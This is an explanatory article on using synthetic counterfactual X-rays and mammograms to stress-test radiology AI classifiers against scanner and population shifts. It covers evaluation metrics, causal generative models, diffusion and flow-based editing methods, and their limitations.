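# Synthetic counterfactual X-rays and mammograms as test data for medical imaging AI

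## Why synthetic test images are wanted and what they could show

Most artificial intelligence in radiology consists of classifiers, programs that take an image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and return a score for a diagnosis or category. Developers train a classifier on images labelled by a radiologist or from a laboratory test. They then test it on other images from the same source, called the in-distribution test set. A good result shows only that the classifier will probably do well on more images of the same kind. A hospital that wants to use the classifier often has different X-ray machines and patients, and it seldom has its own labelled images to test it on.

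One response is to generate the missing test images. A generative model alters a real image to show how it would have looked if one stated attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's recorded sex, had been different and everything else about the case had been the same. The result is called a counterfactual image. Running a classifier on such images is a form of stress test, which measures how performance changes when inputs are deliberately altered.

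### How testers score a classifier

A pneumonia classifier gives each radiograph a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, is misleading when disease is rare. If 1.2% of radiographs show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no" is 98.8% accurate. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the classifier catches more disease and raises more false alarms.

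Two other scores do without a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With more than two categories, testers often compute it for each category against the rest and take the mean. Average precision starts from precision, the share of flagged images that really show the disease. Sort the images from highest score to lowest, let P<sub>k</sub> be the precision and R<sub>k</sub> the sensitivity when the top k images count as flagged, and

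AP = Σ<sub>k</sub> (R<sub>k</sub> − R<sub>k−1</sub>) · P<sub>k</sub>.

A random ordering has an average precision close to the prevalence of the disease, so an unchanged classifier's score will change if the share of diseased images changes. Test sets therefore need the same mix of labels to be comparable. The performance shift is the score on the changed images minus the score on the in-distribution test set, and a negative value means the classifier did worse on the changed images.

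### Failures on other scanners and other patients

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest radiographs from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. The NIH network had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. On a third set, from Indiana, neither network did significantly worse than on patients from its own institution. This is weak evidence that they generalize, because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

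A network trained on both institutions together had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled data from the two, but only 0.815 on data from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and ranking every image by its hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that information is useless, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A separate network identified the hospital from the image with almost no errors. The look of a hospital's images can therefore be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

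Comparisons between hospitals mix differences in machines, patients and working habits. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated the effect of the machine from that of the hospital. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 radiographs from one Fujifilm model in one Spanish hospital. In a second hospital, the AUC fell by 0.098 on the same Fujifilm model, by 0.189 on a Carestream machine, and by 0.335, to chance level, on a General Electric machine. Each test set held only 94 images, so the exact figures are imprecise. The General Electric machine also differed from the Fujifilm in two ways at once, in its image processing and in how its detector converts X-ray exposure into pixel values.

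A classifier's performance can drop even without a change of hospital or machine. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of radiographs and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, whose collection period ended about eleven months later.

*Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites an earlier review in which 81% of published external validations showed a decline in performance, about a quarter of them an AUC loss of 0.10 or more. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports better results, with most external AUCs at 0.90 or higher. It calls generalisation possible but "fragile", with specificity and calibration (the match between predicted probabilities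 and observed frequencies) suffering more than sensitivity. Failure is therefore far from universal, but a hospital cannot tell from a model's in-distribution score whether the model will fail on the hospital's images.

### Five kinds of dataset shift

Any mismatch between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on is called dataset shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish five kinds by which part of the process that produces the data has changed. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly.

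| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(X given Z), how anatomy becomes an image | A classifier that trained on Fujifilm radiographs meets General Electric ones |
| Population | P(Z), the anatomy of the patients | A mammography program that trained on older women meets younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), how the disease shows in the body | Training cases of pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) mostly have a chest drain in place; new, untreated cases do not |
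| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | Pneumonia is on a third of the radiographs at one hospital and on about one in eighty at another |
| Annotation | P(Y given X), how readers label a given image | Radiologists at two clinics put the same mammogram in different density categories |

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examines the pneumothorax case. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and will then report pneumothorax in a patient whose lung has already recovered.

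Castro and colleagues add a test for the direction of cause, which is whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a mammogram could change the breast density a radiologist reads from it, so the image causes the label. It would not change a cancer diagnosis made from a biopsy, so in that case the label, the disease, causes the image. They use "population shift" and "annotation shift" only for tasks where the image causes the label, "prevalence shift" and "manifestation shift" only for tasks where the label causes the image, and "acquisition shift" for both. Much of the stress-testing literature uses "population shift" more loosely, for any difference in who the patients are.

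The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If the new prevalence is known, developers can correct for it by weighting each training case by the ratio of new to old class frequencies. Annotation shift may require a hospital to relabel some of its images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues for identifying the kind of shift before correcting for it, because methods that repair acquisition shift can fail under prevalence shift.

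An altered image can imitate only some kinds of dataset shift. Acquisition shift is a natural candidate because the patient stays the same and only the picture changes. Differences between patient groups are harder to imitate because sex and age affect the anatomy itself. Testers do not need synthetic images for prevalence shift, since they can resample real ones. Annotation shift does not change the image, so altering an image cannot imitate it.

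### Equal scores, different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that classifiers with the same in-distribution score can differ in how much dataset shift harms their performance. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Because the procedure does not distinguish between these models, an arbitrary detail of training, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

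Their medical example is a classifier for diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera (287 images) than on the standard test set (3,712 images), and a test that allowed for the difference in sample size gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. In a parallel experiment with photographs of skin conditions, chance alone could explain the variation between copies for most skin types.

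In this situation, a good model may be among the candidates, but the usual test cannot identify it. This differs from the problem of a shortcut that every model learns because it helps on the training data. A further test that separates the candidates would be useful even if it gave no exact estimate of future performance.

The best such test is a real shifted cohort, meaning labelled images from the other scanner or patient group. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, point out that this cohort has to be large, labelled for the task in question and matched to the original test set, and that it may not exist for rare diseases, small subgroups and new scanners. Their own experiments began with PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest radiographs. After they restricted it to one view of adult patients,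 set the training patients aside and matched for age and pneumonia, the cohort of women on one manufacturer's machines had only 910 images, 65 of them with pneumonia. A hospital can't solve this by waiting for more images either, because, as Castro and colleagues observe, images after deployment come without verified labels.

### Classical perturbations

The older substitute is to distort the in-distribution test set with classical perturbations, which are simple operations on pixel values. With x for a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, gamma correction replaces x by x<sup>γ</sup>, which darkens or lightens the middle tones. A contrast change replaces x by m + c(x − m), where m is the mean brightness and c the chosen factor. Blurring replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. As long as the distortion is mild, the original labels stay valid and the distorted images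 need no new labelling.

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur of chest radiographs at six severities and tested four network designs on the altered images. The tests revealed differences between the designs that had not shown up on the ordinary test set. The AUC often held steady while sensitivity and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold both changed. This would be expected if a distortion raises or lowers all the scores together, because the images keep their ranking but the threshold is no longer in the right place. Clinics use thresholds, so a stress test that reports only the AUC can miss a rise in false alarms.

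Developers routinely distort images during training, a practice called augmentation, and these tests use much the same distortions. A classifier can therefore pass because it was trained on the changes being tested. When Islam and colleagues added gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training, the networks became more robust to those changes, especially DenseNet, an older convolutional design. Stammel and colleagues argue for this reason that classical perturbations can overestimate robustness.

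The other difficulty is deciding how severe the distortion should be. A weak distortion changes nothing measurable, a strong one produces images that no machine would make, and there is no agreed point in between. Stammel and colleagues used a contrast factor of 1.7 throughout. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), which presents its contrast change as an imitation of differences between scanners, uses factors of 0.2, 0.4, 1.8 and 2.5. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets five severity levels according to how similar the distorted image remains to the original on a standard index, and it adds effects particular to X-rays, such as scattered radiation and grid patterns. These levels make distortions comparable with one another but do not establish that a given level corresponds to any real scanner.

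### A mammogram from another machine

A counterfactual image simulates a change to a named scanner rather than a change in a numerical setting. Stammel and colleagues' data included EMBED, a large collection of mammograms. Under the American reporting standard BI-RADS, radiologists assign each mammogram to one of four density categories, from A (mostly fat) to D (extremely dense). A generator that has learned how images from the different machines look can, for example, redraw a category C image from a Selenia Dimensions machine as if it came from a Senograph 2000D, while trying to keep the breast the same. The tester keeps the label C and checks whether a density classifier still assigns it to the new image. Repeating this over a whole test set produces labelled "2000D" images without a radiologist having rated any images from that machine for the purpose.

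The method removes the need for density labels, but the generator still has to learn from images taken by the target scanner, with a record of which machine took them. This means the method cannot be used for a scanner that has just come on the market and has produced no images.

Using the original image's label for the edited image also assumes that the label still fits. In the terms of Castro and colleagues, the image causes the density label, so an edit that brightens the tissue could turn a true C into something a radiologist would call D. A classifier that answered D would then be marked wrong even though it was right. A biopsy result stays true of the patient however the image is edited, but the edit may erase the small signs on which a diagnosis depends.

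### Five claims

If a classifier does worse on counterfactual mammograms, the result can support claims of quite different strength. Δ<sub>syn</sub> is the change in performance on counterfactual images, and Δ<sub>real</sub> is the change on a real shifted cohort.

The weakest claim is sensitivity, meaning that the classifier's output changes when the stated attribute changes. It requires no real cohort, only evidence about the images. In a test of scanner changes on mammograms, for example, the evidence must show that the appearance due to the scanner changed, that the breast did not, and that traces left by the generator did not cause the classifier's output to change. A useful control is to run images through the generator without changing any attribute. Comparing an input with altered copies of itself, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, can expose individual flipped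 answers that cancel out in an average.

A claim about the direction of the effect is a claim that Δ<sub>syn</sub> and Δ<sub>real</sub> have the same sign. Testing it requires real shifted cohorts, which should include cases where performance rises. If every real shift in the comparison lowers performance, a test that always predicts a loss will look perfect.

Underspecification is the reason a buyer with several candidate models wants them ranked. Evidence that synthetic images rank models correctly comes from measuring many classifiers on both the synthetic and the real images. A common summary is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs of classifiers that the two measurements put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (when there are no ties). A correct ranking does not guarantee the correct direction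 of the change in performance, since the classifiers could all improve on the synthetic images, all get worse on the real ones, and still keep their order.

A synthetic test predicts the size of the effect only if Δ<sub>syn</sub> is close to Δ<sub>real</sub>, which is usually measured by the mean absolute error between them. If two classifiers lose 0.02 and 0.06 on synthetic images and 0.05 and 0.15 on real ones, the synthetic test gets the direction and ranking right, but the mean absolute error is 0.06, larger than the average loss of 0.04 that the test predicted. Stammel and colleagues therefore report agreement in sign, rank correlation and mean absolute error separately, and they explicitly do not claim to predict performance in arbitrary new settings.

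The strongest claim is about performance in deployment. At a new hospital, the scanner, patients, disease prevalence and labelling habits may all differ at once, and radiologists will act on some of the classifier's answers and overrule others. Only a prospective study, which follows the classifier in routine use and establishes the true diagnoses, can test a prediction of performance under these conditions. Such evidence is scarce even for tests on real images. None of the studies in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* deployed a classifier prospectively in a working clinic.

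## How the images are made

Researchers make counterfactual images in two ways. In the causal approach, they train a generator that takes the recorded facts about an image, such as its scanner and the patient's sex, as separate inputs, and then they change one of those inputs. In the editing approach, they take a generator that draws radiographs from written descriptions and use it to redraw part of a real image.

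### Abduction, action and prediction

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and from unobserved noise. The equation for the image is

x = f(pa, u),

where x is the image, pa stands for its image parents (the recorded variables that the model treats as its direct causes), and u is everything else that shaped it. "Noise" is a slightly misleading name for u, which includes the patient's anatomy and posture as well as the random grain of the picture.

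Anyone who has f can draw a new Philips radiograph by picking u at random, but it will show an imaginary patient. To keep the patient, the generator has to use the u that belongs to the real image. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised this kind of reasoning, set out three steps:

1. Abduction infers u from the real image and its recorded parents.
2. Action sets a parent to a new value, written do(scanner := Philips), whatever its usual causes.
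3. Prediction computes f again with the new parents and the same u.

Suppose a radiograph's average brightness were 0.40 + 0.10·s + u, where s is 0 for one scanner and 1 for another, and u varies between patients and averages zero. A radiograph from the first scanner with a brightness of 0.47 has u = 0.07. On the second scanner, the same patient's radiograph would have had a brightness of 0.57, compared with an average of 0.50 for that scanner. The counterfactual is brighter than average, like the original, because u stays the same. Nobody can write down the equivalent formula for a whole image, which has tens of thousands of pixels, so a neural network has to learn it from examples.

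The action step also depends on how the model assumes the parents affect one another. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) models chest X-rays on the assumption that age is a cause of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Making a patient older in that model can therefore also add an effusion, and the original diagnosis would no longer fit the image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tests a model in which effusion influences the view, because patients with a severe effusion are less mobile and staff more often X-ray them lying down.

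Such knock-on changes are correct if the tester wants to know what ageing or illness does to a patient. To change one attribute and keep the label, the tester has to hold the other parents fixed. Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner and recorded sex do not influence each other, and they leave the diagnosis out of the model. The signs of pneumonia are then part of u, along with the ribs and the heart, and a change of scanner preserves them only as well as it preserves the rest of u.

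### One chest X-ray on two scanners

The radiographs in PadChest come from machines made by two companies, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for redrawing, for example, a man's radiograph from an Imaging Dynamics machine as if a Philips machine had taken it.

Their generator consists of two networks. An encoder turns the image and its parents into a set of numbers z, the latent variables, which summarise the picture. A decoder turns z and the parents back into a picture, or more exactly into two values for every pixel, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoded means never match the real image perfectly, and the mismatch at each pixel is

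ε = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa).

Together, z and ε make up u, and computing them is the abduction step. The action step replaces "Imaging Dynamics" with "Philips" in the list of parents and leaves "male" as it was. (Stammel and colleagues also change scanner and sex together for some of their tests.) With pa′ for the new list, the prediction step is

x′ = μ(z, pa′) + σ(z, pa′)·ε.

Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the decoder's variance at 0.01 to make training more stable. Since σ is then the same before and after the change, the formula simplifies to

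x′ = x + μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa).

The counterfactual is the original image plus the difference between two decodings of the same z. If no parent changes, the difference is zero and the counterfactual is identical to the original. Any detail too fine for the decoder to reproduce carries over unchanged. This preserves the patient's fine anatomy, but also any fine grain specific to the original scanner, so a test built on these images can miss scanner differences of that kind.

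In PadChest, some Imaging Dynamics radiographs have text imprinted on them, while the Philips ones do not. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, shows that the generator removes this text when it converts an image to Philips and can add it when converting the other way. "Scanner" in such a model therefore means everything that differs between the two sets of images, including how staff labelled them. A classifier that reacts to the text would fail the test, but the tester could not tell from the score whether the text or the detector was responsible. If one maker's machines had also been used on sicker patients, the generator could also treat some signs of illness as part of the scanner difference.

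The images in that paper are small, 224 by 224 pixels for chest X-rays and 224 by 192 for mammograms, whereas a clinical digital mammogram has thousands of pixels on each side. Stammel and colleagues' mammography classifiers predict breast density, which is still visible at this size. These images would be a poor test for a cancer detector, though, because the tiny calcium deposits that can indicate early cancer are mostly not visible in them.

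### The hierarchical autoencoder

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder. "Variational" refers to the way it is fitted: for each image, the encoder returns a probability distribution over z, written q(z | x, pa), instead of a single value. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability the model assigns to the real image:

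log p(x | pa) ≥ E[log p(x | z, pa)] − KL(q(z | x, pa) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from z and the parents. E averages over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution for this image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from p(z), the distribution of z before an image is seen. Stammel and colleagues multiply the KL term by a weight β. A larger β makes z carry less information and usually makes the images less sharp.

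The KL term encourages the generator to represent the scanner separately from the patient. Storing information about an image in z raises the KL term, but giving the decoder the parents, pa, does not. The objective therefore favours leaving out of z whatever the parents already reveal, so that z describes the patient and pa supplies the look of the scanner, but it does not guarantee this separation.

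A plain autoencoder with a single set of latent variables tends to produce blurred pictures. The hierarchical version has many layers of them, z<sub>L</sub> down to z<sub>1</sub>, and the distribution of each layer depends on the layers above it:

p(z) = p(z<sub>L</sub>) · p(z<sub>L−1</sub> | z<sub>L</sub>) · … · p(z<sub>1</sub> | z<sub>2</sub>, …, z<sub>L</sub>).

The decoder starts from a small array of learned numbers and works down to an array the size of the image. At each layer, it adds a learned function of that layer's latent variables and the parents:

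h<sub>i</sub> = h<sub>i+1</sub> + f<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, pa).

Because the parents enter at every layer, a change of scanner can alter the overall contrast as well as the fine texture.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the prior distribution p(z) does not depend on the parents, so z is part of the unobserved noise. In the second, the prior depends on the parents, p(z | pa), so z would also have been different on another scanner. The second design allows three kinds of counterfactual. A direct effect changes the parents and keeps z, an indirect effect changes z and keeps the parents, and a total effect changes both. In their experiments with handwritten digits, total effects followed the requested change more faithfully but were more likely to drift from the original image.

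Roschewitz and colleagues use the prior that depends on the parents and keep z fixed, which gives a direct effect. This is the natural choice for a test meant to keep the patient the same, but z can retain information about the original scanner, because with this prior such information no longer raises the KL term. A z inferred from an Imaging Dynamics image can then carry some of that scanner's look into the counterfactual Philips version.

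### When the requested change does not appear

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem. A generator could produce convincing images for any parents when it sampled z at random, but it returned a nearly unchanged image when given the z of a real image and new parents. The inferred z contained enough information for the decoder to reproduce the original appearance without using the parents.

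They address this with an extra round of training. They first train a classifier on real images to predict each parent, then freeze it. Next, they take a real image, draw a random new value for each parent, generate the counterfactual, and adjust the generator's weights so that the classifier assigns a higher probability to the new values. Because this training can degrade what the generator had learned, they add a constraint that its average ELBO on real images must not get worse.

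Roschewitz and colleagues cite later work in which this fine-tuning exaggerated attributes it was not meant to change, a fault known as attribute amplification. If changing the recorded sex also made an effusion more conspicuous, the altered image would be easier to diagnose than the original, and the stress test would overstate the diagnostic model's robustness. Training against the classifier's probabilities instead of hard yes-or-no labels reduces the effect. Roschewitz and colleagues found their images good enough without fine-tuning and left it out.

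Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, object to classifier guidance because a classifier trained on biased data passes its bias on to the generator, which is then used to test for the same kind of bias. They show a patient with an effusion and a pacemaker for whom a classifier-guided method left the diseased area unchanged, because the classifier had associated the disease with the device. The objection applies to the fine-tuning round and much less to a generator trained on the ELBO alone, although that generator also learns from the correlations in its training images.

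Pawlowski and colleagues introduced deep structural causal models in 2020, using neural networks in place of hand-written equations and an autoencoder of limited capacity for the image. The method worked on low-resolution images, with σ close to zero. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, this setting made the autoencoder behave almost like an invertible function, which helped abduction, but randomly drawn samples looked poor. Their 2023 hierarchical version dropped the near-zero σ and produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays at 192 by 192 pixels. The models of Roschewitz and colleagues and of Stammel and colleagues are based directly on it.

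### Running a generator backwards

Diffusion models, the technology behind most text-to-image programs, offer another way to do abduction. Training mixes an image x<sub>0</sub> with random noise ε in growing proportions,

x<sub>t</sub> = √ᾱ<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − ᾱ<sub>t</sub>) · ε,

where ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A network learns to predict the noise from x<sub>t</sub>, the step number and a condition such as a text or a list of attributes. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

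The original procedure also adds new random noise at every step. A variant called DDIM does not, so each starting noise leads to one image, and the program can run the steps in reverse, from a real image to the noise that would have produced it. That noise serves as u. The tester then changes the condition and runs the process forwards from u.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) applies this procedure to Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and keeps the model's weights frozen. A trainable side network about half the model's size feeds in the attributes, and each attribute also takes the place of a word in the prompt. The vector for that word is c + g(y), where c is a learned placeholder and g(y) is a learned linear function of the attribute's value y. A user can therefore request, for example, a slightly larger volume of the brain's ventricles. The paper found that text prompts alone could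 not make such graded changes in brain scans and often altered unrelated attributes.

A shortcut that takes less computation is to skip abduction. Morão, Santinha and colleagues (2024) did this with breast MRI in *Counterfactual MRI Data Augmentation using Conditional Denoising Diffusion Generative Models*. The image files record the manufacturer, field strength, and numerical settings such as slice thickness and echo time. They added random noise to an image until pictures taken with different settings became hard to tell apart, then removed the noise under the new settings. In the version they selected, this point came after 50 of 1,000 steps. The noise is random rather than inferred from the image, so the anatomy survives only because so little noise is added. More noise would allow a bigger change of scanner but would risk altering more of the patient's anatomy in the image.

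Flow matching replaces the many small denoising steps with a continuous path. Let z<sub>0</sub> be the image in compressed form and z<sub>1</sub> a sample of pure noise. Training draws a straight line between them,

z<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)·z<sub>0</sub> + t·z<sub>1</sub>,

and teaches a network v to predict the direction of travel, z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>0</sub>, from the current point, the time t and the parents. Many such lines pass near any given point, so the network learns an average direction, and the paths it traces are curved. Following v from t = 0 to t = 1 turns an image into noise, and following it from t = 1 to t = 0 turns noise into an image. In theory the two journeys undo each other exactly. In practice the computer moves in small discrete steps and a small error remains.

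RadCF, the generator of Xing and colleagues, works this way. An encoder E compresses the radiograph, the flow carries the result to noise under the real parents, and this noise is u. The flow then runs back under the new parents, and a decoder D produces the picture. With T for the journey from noise to compressed image, abduction and prediction are

u = T<sup>−1</sup>(E(x), pa) and x′ = D(T(u, pa′)).

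Xing and colleagues argue that a flow separates u from the parents better than diffusion because it reaches pure noise at a definite time, t = 1. Diffusion only approaches pure noise, so it leaves traces of the image, including its old attributes, in u. Compressing the image is a weakness because no later step can restore details the encoder discarded. In their comparison, a flow that worked directly on pixels returned the original image more exactly after a null intervention.

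### Adapting a ready-made generator

Training such a model from scratch takes far more images with complete records than most hospitals have. Xing and colleagues therefore adapt a generator already trained on another collection, a step they call specialisation. What they change depends on how the generator fails to match the new task.

A structural mismatch means that the generator has no input for the parent. It may have learned what older patients look like, for example, but provide no way to request a different age. Xing and colleagues add the input and adapt the flow to respond to it. In an acquisition mismatch, the new hospital's images look different because of its scanners, protocols or image processing, and the old encoder and decoder cannot reproduce them properly. The encoder and decoder are therefore retrained along with the flow. When only the flow was adapted, radiographs from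 the new collection came back distorted around the lungs even though no attribute had changed. A measurement mismatch arises when the generator takes free text, which represents the attribute only loosely. In that case, they feed in the recorded values where the text used to enter.

A small add-on called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts the flow. It leaves each large table of weights W in the network unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B·A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a B of 1,000 by 8 and an A of 8 by 1,000 have only 16,000 to train. In RadCF the add-on has 24 million trainable numbers, against 766 million for a flow trained from scratch. The remedy for acquisition mismatch also retrains the 84 million numbers of the encoder and decoder.

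In the main experiment, the generator was pretrained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and then adapted to the NIH's chest radiographs. The parents were age, sex, effusion and view. The view is posteroanterior if the beam enters at the patient's back, usually with the patient standing, and anteroposterior if it enters at the front, which is common for patients in bed. With only 5% of the NIH training data, the adapted generator changed the view successfully in 99.3% of cases, according to a classifier trained on real images, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%. With all the NIH training data, the adapted generator's rate was 99.8%.

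This is encouraging for hospitals with small archives, but view is a favourable case because it affects the whole image and the generator had already seen both views in CheXpert. Scanner was not among the parent variables, so the experiment did not test whether a few thousand images would be enough for a generator to learn how images from an unfamiliar scanner look.

### RadEdit, an editor with two masks

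Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays to make a different kind of test image, in which a patient has a chest drain but no longer has a pneumothorax. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections. For one collection, they conditioned the model on the "impression" of the radiologist's report, a short summary of the main findings. For the other two, they used a list of the recorded abnormalities.

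The simplest way to edit with such a model is to give it the image and a prompt that says the lungs are normal. This removes the drain together with the pneumothorax. In CANDID-PTX, the collection that Pérez-García and colleagues edited, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. Normal reports mostly accompany images without drains, so a model trained on images paired with reports learns to associate a normal chest with the absence of a drain. The same kind of edit also lowered the contrast and altered the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

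RadEdit prevents unwanted changes with two masks, which are outlines drawn on the image. The edit mask covers the area that should change, such as a pneumothorax. The keep mask covers what must stay, such as a chest drain.

1. Inversion. The program makes a series of ever noisier copies of the image, each with its own independent noise. It then works backwards through the series and calculates, for each step, the exact random contribution that would take the model from one copy to the next cleaner one. It stores the copies and these contributions. Replaying them under the original prompt would return the original image.
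2. Two predictions. Starting from the noisiest copy, the model predicts the noise once with the new prompt, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", and once with no prompt at all.
3. Guidance. Inside the edit mask, the program exaggerates the influence of the prompt. It uses ε<sub>none</sub> + w·(ε<sub>prompt</sub> − ε<sub>none</sub>) with w = 15, so the difference between the two predictions counts fifteen times. Outside the edit mask it uses ε<sub>none</sub>, the prediction without a prompt.
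4. One step. The program removes some of the noise and adds the stored random contribution for that step, which holds the picture close to the original.
5. Restoration. Inside the keep mask, it overwrites the result with the stored copy at the same noise level. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until no noise is left.

The stored contributions are much like u on the causal route, since they hold whatever the prompt does not explain about the image. The weight can be this high because the guidance is restricted to the edit mask. The high weight removes the disease completely inside the mask, and the prompt has no direct influence on the rest of the chest.

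Much of the image usually lies in neither mask. In RadEdit, the model can alter this area slightly to fit its surroundings. DiffEdit, an older method, uses a single mask and pastes the original image back everywhere outside it. Pasting can leave a visible seam, and a classifier might respond to the seam instead of the missing disease. DiffEdit also generates its mask automatically, and on these images the masks missed parts of the pneumothorax and often included the drain.

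The masks depend on the available annotations. For removing signs of COVID-19, Pérez-García and colleagues had only boxes around the affected areas, so they used the boxes as the edit mask and everything else as the keep mask, which left no free area between the two. To add disease to healthy lungs, they used the outline of the lungs as the edit mask. All these edits are made on a compressed version of the image, in which each cell represents a block of pixels, so the keep mask protects a thin tube less precisely than its outline on the full-size image suggests.

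A final filter discards failed edits. It uses BioViL-T, a pair of networks that turn chest X-rays and reports into vectors in such a way that an image and a matching text lie close together. ΔI is the change in the image's vector from the original to the edited version, and ΔT is the corresponding change in the text's vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖),

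and Pérez-García and colleagues drop every image that scores below 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, which sounds lenient, although unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions usually lie very close to 90 degrees. They took the threshold over from earlier work on ordinary photographs. The filter can also catch cases in which the original report did not fit the original image. By their own account, it is not suited to detecting the artefacts that the older editing methods produce, and it makes the test set depend on another model that may itself be biased.

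### Editing by prompt alone

Two more recent editors do not use masks, which take experts time to draw. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing programs without any new training. One is RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had adapted to chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. The other is Stable Diffusion's standard image-to-image procedure, which adds a limited amount of noise to a picture and then removes it guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Morão and colleagues do much the same with scanner settings.

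Two numbers control the result. Strength, from 0 to 1, sets how much noise the program adds and therefore how much the image can change. The guidance scale is the weight w from the RadEdit procedure, here applied to the whole image. Cooke and colleagues tried ten values of each on five normal radiographs, and a radiologist picked the most realistic combination, a strength of 0.4 and a guidance scale of 4. (The two numbers are printed in the opposite order in the paper, but only this reading fits the ranges tested.) Generating an image takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Prompts have to be short and name a clearly defined finding. The method has no way to prevent related findings from being added, and an enlarged heart often appeared when the prompt was for something else.

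To build their image editor, PRISM, Kumar and colleagues turned CheXpert's table of labels into captions, such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly", and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the X-rays paired with these captions. CheXpert records whether an image shows medical devices, so the captions can mention them, and a user can prompt for the same chest without devices. The paper shows examples in which PRISM removes either the disease or the device and keeps the other.

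This qualifies the lesson of the chest drain, because a prompt can separate two things that usually occur together if the training captions name both and enough images show one without the other. However, the evidence for PRISM is incomplete on removing disease while leaving the device in place, which matters most for a pneumothorax test. The paper relies mainly on example pictures for this, and its measured comparison with an older method covers only the removal of devices. PRISM also filters its images with a laxer threshold than RadEdit, 0.1 instead of 0.2, on a score of the same form.

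### Choosing a route

The choice of method depends first on whether the change is confined to one part of the image. A scanner affects every pixel, and sex and age alter the size and shape of the whole chest, so nobody could draw an edit mask around their effects. A written prompt doesn't help much either, because the impression section of a radiologist's report summarises findings and seldom names the machine. A generator trained on such reports therefore has little opportunity to link a manufacturer's name with how its images look. A pneumothorax, however, occupies a definite part of the chest. An expert can outline it, and redrawing the whole image to add or remove it risks unnecessary changes elsewhere.

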